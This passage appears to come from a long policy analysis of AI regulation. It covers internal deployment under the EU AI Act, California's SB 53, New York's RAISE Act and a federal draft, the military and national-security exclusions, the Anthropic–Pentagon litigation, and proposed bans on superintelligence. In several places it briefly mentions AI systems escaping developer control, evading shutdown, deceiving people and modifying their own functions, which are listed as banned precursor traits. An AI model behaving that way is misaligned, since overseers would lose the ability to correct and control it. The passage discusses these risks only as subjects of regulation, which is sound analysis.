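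But this wouldn't achieve much on its own. The heaviest duties for AI systems fall on high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and border control, and AI research isn't one of them. For a powerful internal model, the most important duties are those on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply once a company places the model on the market, and the article on the Act's scope doesn't mention putting a general-purpose model into service.

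Pistillo tries to close this gap with Recital 97, which provides that when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. A model that does AI research needs tools, computing power and access to files, so in practice the company will have built it into a system. On this view, the company places the model on the market when its own researchers start using it.

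The best counterargument is in the same recital, under which the duties for models should not apply to an "own model" used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, provided nobody's rights are affected. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, first published in July 2025, similarly give internal use that is essential to a product as an example of placing a model on the market.

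Much therefore depends on the word "essential". A company could argue that its engineers would have built the next product without the model, only more slowly. A regulator could reply that if the model wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments, the product would not exist in a similar form without it. The regulator's argument seems stronger the more the company relies on its model. But it doesn't apply if a company spends years using a model to build an even more powerful one and sells neither.

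Article 3(63) is another obstacle, because it leaves out models used for research before release. Pistillo's critics could say that this exactly describes internal AI research. He could answer that lawmakers meant models being studied, not models doing the research. Both readings fit the words. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but recitals are not binding and can't override a clear article, so Pistillo's argument is fragile because it depends so heavily on Recital 97.

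### Science or product development

Even if the Act covers internal deployment, a company could claim that its internal model serves only science and falls under Article 2(6). Pistillo thinks this would rarely succeed, because few companies train their strongest models for a single purpose. He borrows a distinction between scientific research and product development from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions that use less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research may use a pilot plant or full-scale production.

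Under this distinction, scientific research in AI would include training a small model to behave badly to study how the behaviour arises, and examining a model's internals to see how it computes its answers. Research into making training runs faster or the next model more capable would count as product development.

The purpose part of this test is useful, although Pistillo admits that results from pure research often end up in later products. The scale part is weaker. Pistillo notes that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and it is harder to infer purpose from an amount of computing than from a weight of chemicals.

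Under the Act, a company that plans to release a model has to assess its risks during development as well as afterwards. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also agreed to describe how they have used the model to develop other models, and to consider whether it could automate AI research. If the Act does not cover internal models, a company that never releases its most capable model might have none of these obligations. Pistillo calls this an enforcement distortion, because the Act could apply to a modest internal system and leave out a much more powerful model.

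That is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to interpret the current law as he does. Lawmakers wrote a product law and may not have expected a model's most important use to come before anyone bought it. They amended the Act in July 2026 without addressing the point.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could test whether its authority covers internal models by asking a company about one and seeing whether the company objected, but it would first need to know that the model existed.

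### California's rule on internal use

American lawmakers came to the subject later and were more direct. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, requires reports of critical safety incidents. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that amount, so it does not have to finish or release anything first.

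Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people or escaping its developer's control. The plan must cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

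SB 53 has no general exemption for research. A company can't avoid its duty under the law by calling a model a prototype, because that duty doesn't depend on the model's purpose. However, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a company can send an unfinished model to a safety tester without first publishing the report required for a public launch.

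This approach is more practical than arguing over whether a company's own engineers count as a market, but it has weaknesses. The company writes its own plan, assesses its own risks and decides what to put in the summary. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company of this size. As with incident reports, the public can't normally see the summaries. And as training methods improve, an important internal model could fall below the computing threshold and never appear in a summary.

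### New York's exception for universities

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with the same thresholds for computing and revenue and nearly the same duties on internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

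New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are engaged in academic research. The exemption depends on both the institution and the work, so it doesn't cover a company's research department or a university's business activities. This condition is easier to apply than the EU's "sole purpose" condition, because anyone can look up whether a college is accredited.

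For now the exemption probably changes very little. No university is known to have trained a model using 10^26 operations, which costs far more than most academic budgets allow. The exemption could matter if a company paid for the computing and a university carried out the training. The company might say that the university was the developer, and the university might say that it was doing academic research. As long as both claims were accepted, nobody would have to report the model.

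The version of the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 addressed part of this problem by giving a developer's duties to whoever acquired all its rights in a model. That would cover a full sale to a company. It would help less if the university kept some rights, or if its researchers moved to the company and trained a similar model there.

### The federal draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has circulated a discussion draft of a federal AI bill. According to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety plan that covers both internal and external deployment decisions. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, within 15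 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

The main addition is that each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. It would have access to company materials and send its reports to CAISI. Under California's law, the state sees only what a company chooses to write about its internal models, while an auditor could ask to see the evidence. Since the developer would choose and presumably pay its auditor, the value of the audits would depend heavily on how strict CAISI was about revoking the licences of lenient auditors.

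The summary mentions no exemption for research or universities. It does describe a three-year bar on enforcing state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. California's and New York's rules on internal use would be hard to classify, because a company that uses one model to build another is both using AI and developing it. The company could argue that the federal law had displaced the state rule, and the state could argue that it had not. Europeans are having a similar dispute over the AI Act.

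| Law | What triggers duties | Who is exempt | Who is told about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release or putting into service, and perhaps internal use that is essential to a product | Systems made solely for science, and work before release | The Commission, if the Act covers the model |
| SB 53 | Starting to train a frontier model, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers, from most duties | California's Office of Emergency Services |
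| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Universities doing academic research, and smaller developers from most duties | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Federal draft | Developing frontier models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers, from most duties | A licensed auditor, which reports to CAISI |

A company with a powerful model that it never planned to sell could arguably say nothing about it to EU regulators while sending California officials a summary of its risks every three months. None of the American texts would stop the company from building or using the model. They only require it to plan for the risks and report them. Those requirements are easier to justify for research than a licence would be, but they would not be enough if lawmakers decided that companies should not build certain models at all.

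## Military and national security AI outside civilian law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act puts military, defence and national security systems wholly outside the Act, including its reporting duties. A defence ministry can keep a powerful internal model from EU regulators without having to argue, as a company would, that the Act does not cover it. American rules on the government's use of AI exclude much the same systems. The limits on secret state AI therefore come mostly from inside governments, and sometimes from a supplier's contract, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed in 2026.

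### What Article 2(3) excludes

The Act does not apply to AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Article 2 Scope* shows that lawmakers kept this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a software company that builds a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself. It also covers systems that stay abroad while people in the EU use their output exclusively for these purposes, so an intelligence service could buy analysis from a foreign company whose system no EU regulator has seen.

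The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. Recital 24, in the official text from the Council of the European Union, explains how the exclusion applies to systems with more than one use.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor builds a targeting system for an army | No | Nobody |
| A contractor sells one surveillance system to both an intelligence service and the police | Yes | The contractor, though the intelligence service may use the system freely |
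| Police borrow an army's system for analysing drone footage for a week | Yes, for the police use | The police |
| An intelligence service buys an ordinary commercial system | Not to the service's use | The seller, as for any other sale |

Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusions also mention AI models. A company that trained a very large general-purpose model solely for an army might therefore still have to notify the Commission and give it a risk assessment. Governments would probably reply that the same paragraph protects their powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work. No court seems to have ruled on this.

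### When a military system moves to civilian use

A police force that borrows an army's AI system must make sure the system complies with the Act, even if it uses the system only temporarily. But the regulator may not know about the loan, and the police may not know how the army's contractor trained the system.

In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says checking a system at this point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may well make a system reliable, but military certification mainly tests whether it works for soldiers,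 which is little evidence of whether it would treat a protester or an asylum seeker fairly.

The EU funds some of this work. Besliu describes two projects under the European Defence Fund, one worth €18 million on AI for military settings with little data and one worth €13.5 million on handling cyber incidents in military networks. Two companies in these projects also develop dual-use AI. One of them, Hensoldt, says nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. Neither company has explained what stops data and tools from moving between its military and civilian work. No single EU institution tracks the systems after a project ends, so any such transfer might leave no record outside the companies.

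### How governments won the wording

The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. Governments then pushed to exclude national security too, according to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which draws on an analysis of more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Sweden, Finland and four other countries later supported the French position. A source in the European Parliament told the journalists that the battle was one of the toughest in the negotiations "and we lost it".

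Maggiore and colleagues write that police could now use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations if they had national security concerns. Recital 24 makes this harder because it keeps law enforcement and public security under the Act, so a police force would have to claim that its purpose was exclusively national security. But the force makes that judgment itself, and protesters can't challenge it unless they find out about the system. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exclusion to have little effect because national constitutions still protect people's rights.

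The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on telephone and internet records, the court held that governments are exempt from EU law on national security grounds only when they act entirely on their own. If they require a private company to keep or hand over data, EU law applies. Article 2(3) of the AI Act also exempts private companies. Vogiatzoglou thinks the case law overrides this exclusion and that a future ruling could narrow it.

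However, in 2020 the court was interpreting privacy legislation that already covered telecoms companies, and it did not say that every new EU law must reach as far. Lawmakers may be free to write a product law that leaves out defence contractors. The argument from the 2020 ruling is stronger for data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place. If an intelligence service feeds its AI records from an internet provider, the service may be outside the AI Act, but the provider still has to obey EU privacy rules.

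Governments have other arguments for the exemption besides their treaty responsibility for national security. For military systems, Recital 24 describes public international law as the better framework for regulating the use of lethal force. Governments also need to protect secrets. An intelligence service that described its systems to an outside regulator might reveal what it can detect, and allies who had supplied data might stop sharing it. These are good reasons to keep the Commission from inspecting an intelligence service's systems, but they don't explain why an independent body in the service's own country shouldn't inspect them.

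The term "national security" is also vague. The Court of Justice distinguishes it from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. Verfassungsblog points out that a developer can hardly apply that test in advance, because it doesn't yet know what threats its system will meet.

Some governments have cited national security to block scrutiny of welfare algorithms. Spain uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. When the campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused on national security grounds, according to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026). The Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access in 2025. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for denying an equality watchdog access to an algorithm used in social services. Neither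 case involved the AI Act. Prabu and Wisniak work for an organisation that campaigns against the Act's national security exclusion, but they cite no government that has yet used that exclusion, Article 2(3), as a pretext. The Spanish case shows that a court can reject such a claim, although it took seven years and Civio already knew that the program existed.

### The Council of Europe and South Korea

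The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Verfassungsblog calls this hard to justify because the older European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. People can still use the older treaty to take a government to the human rights court in Strasbourg, which reduces the effect of the exclusion. That court sometimes hears challenges to secret surveillance from people who can't prove they were watched.

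South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, and leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies. The president has wide discretion over the decree, but the government at least has to define the category in a legal text, whereas under the EU Act an agency can decide for itself that its system is outside the law.

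### American rules and what Congress hears

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued the main rules on federal agencies' use of AI. They require extra safeguards for uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but they don't cover AI in national security systems. Federal law defines those systems broadly. The examples in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) include information systems used for intelligence work, commanding military forces and equipment integral to a weapon.

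President Biden tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with a memorandum on AI in national security. An accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer somebody's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also required them to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies had to keep an inventory of other high-impact uses and assess their risks, although senior officials could waive some of the safeguards.

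These prohibitions were presidential policy and never became a statute, so a president can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, which had called for the memorandum, and told officials to review the actions taken under that order. He did not publicly revoke the memorandum itself that year.

The Pentagon has since moved towards accepting all legal uses of AI. On 9 January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Surveillance of Americans must still comply with the constitution and the surveillance statutes, but no American statute bans lethal autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can change it.

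In June 2026 an order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. This can show officials what a company has built, but it doesn't show outsiders what agencies do with the model afterwards. The administration has also announced an AI Force. To make it a separate armed service, Congress would normally have to pass a law, as it did for the Space Force in 2019, and that law could include reporting duties.

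Congress hears more about secret work than the public does. Intelligence agencies must keep its two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", though a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members. The Pentagon must report every year on its special access programmes, the most tightly restricted military projects. It must also normally notify the defence committees 30 days before starting a new one. For the most sensitive of these, it can leave details out of the report and brief only the leading members of each committee.

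None of these duties depends on how capable an AI model is. If an agency trained a very powerful model inside an existing programme, the committees might see only a larger computing budget. In the 2026 defence authorisation law, however, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI, which is due to report in early 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports would help, but they could cover only incidents that the suppliers are able to see.

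### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they permitted offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never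 raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to end all business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal in early March under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

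On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that one of the two laws, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic. That law requires the Pentagon to explain a designation to committees of Congress. Hegseth's letters to them didn't describe any milder measures he had considered.

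A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

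The two courts described Anthropic's control over its models differently. The California court found that the military restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery. The appeals court pointed to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a supplier can train refusals into its next model even if it has no control over the one already installed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, so they have a chance to find such refusals.

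The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. This is a serious argument. Voters can remove an elected government, while a supplier's managers answer mainly to its owners, and Amodei had himself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

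The argument is less satisfying where lawmakers have set no specific limit. There, a supplier's contract may be the only outside restraint on a use, and it is a weak one. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms. Its refusal also did not bind other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship was breaking down. After the September ruling, a supplier that trains a safety limit into a model also risks losing its defence business.

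The dispute was still unresolved in early December. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

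### What is known about secret state models

Governments openly buy frontier models and adapt them. Examples include Claude Gov and Anthropic's Mythos model. News reports cited by the California court said that the NSA had begun using Mythos by about April 2026, while the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a risk. In 2024, researchers at Chinese military institutes published a paper describing a model they had adapted from Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Outsiders know about the work because of that paper.

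There is no good public evidence that any government has secretly trained a frontier model. This is weak reassurance, because no AI law would require a government to declare one. The United States publishes its total intelligence spending but withholds most of the details, and it kept the existence of its spy satellite agency secret for three decades.

A model trained from scratch would be harder to keep secret, because a large training run leaves traces and colleagues might notice specialists disappearing from companies and universities. But a government could avoid much of this by paying a company to do the work in an existing data centre, or by further training a model it had already licensed. Outsiders would see an ordinary contract, and even the original supplier might not know how the government had changed its model.

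Governments have defensible reasons to do such work secretly. A service that defends networks needs to know what a hostile state's best model could do, and describing its own model would help that state prepare. But the service's model could also attack networks or search a whole population's communications. As with the American biological projects of 2001, people inside the programme might sincerely consider it defensive, while outsiders who learned of it would not.

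### Oversight that keeps secrets

The AI Act already provides a way to check sensitive systems without making them public. Once its high-risk rules take effect, police and border authorities will have to register many of their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national regulators can see. If such an authority develops a high-risk system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with a security clearance may read them. The need for secrecy alone therefore doesn't justify exempting national security systems from all outside checks. The treaties may prevent the EU from requiring such checks, but each member state could adopt similar rules for its own services.

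Inspectors with security clearance already examine some intelligence agencies. In Britain, judges at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office approve surveillance warrants, and its inspectors visit the services. They depend heavily on what the services tell them. For example, a British tribunal held in 2023 that from late 2014 MI5 had broken the rules on storing intercepted data, but the commissioner's office did not learn of the problem until 2019. Inspectors of secret AI would need the right to search computer systems themselves and enough technical staff to understand what they found.

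Unlike inspectors, legislative committees can refuse to fund a programme. But their members have little time, few technical advisers and no freedom to discuss what they hear. Committees also depend on the cooperation of the agencies they oversee. In 2014 the CIA admitted that its employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff who were investigating its interrogation programme. A committee could reduce this dependence by hiring AI specialists with security clearances.

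Inspectors and committees could check what they find against a classified register of powerful models. The American framework of 2024 required agencies to keep annual inventories of their high-impact AI uses. The register could also record who approved each model, its purpose, how much computing went into it and which company supplied it. The public would not see the entries, but leaving out a model would be a violation in itself, as leaving out a laboratory would have been under the failed biological protocol. If one register covered every agency, someone could also review related projects together, which nobody in the American government did with the biological projects in 2001.

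Logs can show how people actually used a system, and reviewers can read them months later, when an operation is over and the details are less sensitive. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases over about ten years in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance tools, some of them to spy on partners or former partners. An audit caught one employee within days, but several other cases were discovered only because the employees confessed. Logs are of little use unless someone reads them, and the people whose work they record should not have access to them.

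Claude Gov already produces a limited record of this kind. It assigns risk scores to prompts, which Anthropic cannot see and which don't affect what the model does. A cleared inspector could use the scores to choose which sessions to examine, without letting the supplier see or interrupt military operations. Reviewing logs afterwards can't undo an unlawful strike or restore people's privacy, but it would let someone outside the operating unit find out whether the Pentagon was using the model lawfully, which Anthropic's contract never allowed.

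## Proposed bans on superintelligence: what they would still allow

Superintelligence would be AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of mental work. California's and New York's laws would let a company build it if the company planned for the risks and reported them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would forbid it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would also forbid it. The institute, a Californian organisation, has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

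The bill mostly bans systems for what they can do, which is awkward for testers because they may have to hold a dangerous model to find out that it is dangerous. The treaty mostly limits the computing used in training, which inspectors can check more easily, but the same amount of computing produces a stronger model every year.

### The American bill

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Three weeks later, the definition covered AI that "exceeds" people across most domains, according to the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that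 only equalled people would have counted under the first version but might not under the second. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for frontier developers. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train or modify an advanced system, fine-tune one (train a finished model a little further to change how it behaves), or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

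Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that after the pause, developers would file a plan with the department before starting work and need its approval before a public release. The department could inspect models and order their owners to change them, disable them or disconnect them from the internet. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The government could also dissolve the company.

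Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, and one of the bill's sponsors wants a pause and a ban to be the party's first priority in the new Congress, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report. President Trump has resisted this kind of regulation and could veto a ban.

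### Precursor traits and existing models

The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to an article by Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

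If a system had any one of these traits, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside their own organisation. A company could not argue, as it might under the EU's AI Act, that the law does not cover a model it never releases.

Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw models that people already use. The sponsors' own press release supports his objection, since they wrote in it that today's models can get around restrictions to hack computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1 per cent in March. Lawyers could argue about whether that "greatly accelerates" research, but it is harder to deny that the systems automate some of it.

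The sponsors may well intend this result. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and gave AI that develops new AI as an example. If the sponsors do intend it, the two sides largely agree about what the bill would do and disagree about whether it would be good. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours technological innovation, says a ban would deprive the country of medical advances, scientific research and lower prices. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

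Even people who want a ban have reason to worry about its wording, because most of these traits are matters of degree. Any good coding assistant speeds up AI research to some extent, and nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. Unless the law sets thresholds, prosecutors would have to decide how much is too much, and two companies with similar models could not be sure of the same treatment.

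The penalty for recklessness could also discourage testing. A person is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. An executive who had read a report that the company's model could hack networks would be at greater legal risk than one who had never ordered the test. A court might also treat deliberate ignorance as reckless, but a prosecutor would have to prove that it was deliberate.

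Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. It would leave out most of the traits, but it would still need a limit on how much AI development the systems themselves could do. Reason points out that the present bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A company whose models do a quarter of its research would need to know whether the limit was 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

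### Who could still hold a banned system

The sponsors justify the bill partly by the test incidents of summer 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. How the bill treats testers matters because a ban on such tests would have prevented the incidents but also kept everyone from learning what the models could do.

Some people would have to hold banned systems, at least briefly. The department is supposed to monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer that found a precursor trait could presumably report it and keep the model while engineers removed the trait under supervision. Officials would also need access to the model to check that the trait was gone.

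The sponsors' one-page summary mentions no exemption for outside safety researchers or defence agencies, although a document that short could easily omit one. Without an exemption, a testing firm that received a copy of a model to check whether it could attack networks would possess a banned system if the model proved able to. So would researchers who deliberately trained a model to behave badly, as Anthropic did with its 80 faulty exercises. Congress could copy the British law on abuse images and let the department authorise testers.

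If criminals found a way past a released model's safeguards, its developer would normally fine-tune the model to refuse the new kind of request. During the pause, that would be illegal for any advanced system, and the department might not yet have the staff to order or approve the change. An exception for safety updates would solve this, but developers could also use it to pass off forbidden training as safety work. A single round of training can improve both a model's safeguards and its abilities, and an outsider would see only that the weights had changed.

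Defence agencies might escape the ban even without an exemption. Schlangen describes it as applying to any person, and American courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in a 2019 patent case involving the Postal Service. Unless the bill defines "person" more broadly, the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply to it. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which private citizens may not make but the American government keeps in the thousands.

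The Pentagon relies on companies for its AI, and the ban would still apply to them. The Pentagon would have to train models with its own staff or ask Congress for an exemption that covered contractors.

An agency responsible for defending American networks would have a serious argument for an exemption. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The agency would want to know what that company's next model could do, and the surest way to find out is to build something similar. But other countries would notice the exemption. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and China would be unlikely to sign one while American agencies were free to continue in secret.

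### The treaty's limits

The draft treaty is based on the view that no country can safely stop alone. The United States and China would lead a coalition, bring in nearly every other state, and keep the limits in place until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

The proposal's main rule sorts new training runs by size. A separate rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows what an unmonitored laboratory could do with 16 of them.

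| Size of training run | Treaty rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | More than 5 years |

These times assume that one H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and that a training run typically gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. Sixteen chips then do about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They reach 10^22 operations in roughly 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and take a hundred times as long to reach 10^24. The laboratory could halve these times by using less precise arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast.

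The upper limit is low enough to rule out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again from scratch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the two took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

The two rules work together reasonably well. A small laboratory can carry out any run that needs no approval, and it would need about five years to reach the forbidden size. But nothing physical stops it from continuing past the approval threshold, which it would cross on the nineteenth day. If it kept going for a year, it would do about 20 times the amount of computation that requires approval, on chips that nobody monitors.

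Someone with more money could connect many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would together reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if sending data between them took no time, but ordinary internet links would slow the run considerably. The chips would cost about $50 million, which many governments and companies could afford. Each site would stay within the chip limit, but the run as a whole would break the treaty. The chemical treaty leaves a similar gap for its smallest laboratories, but even thousands of them could hardly supply an army with chemical weapons.

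A limit on training also needs a rule for models that already exist. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120B, and further training with far fewer than 10^22 operations can noticeably improve a model at a particular task. If the law counted only the new operations, a laboratory could start from a model it could not legally have trained.

### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

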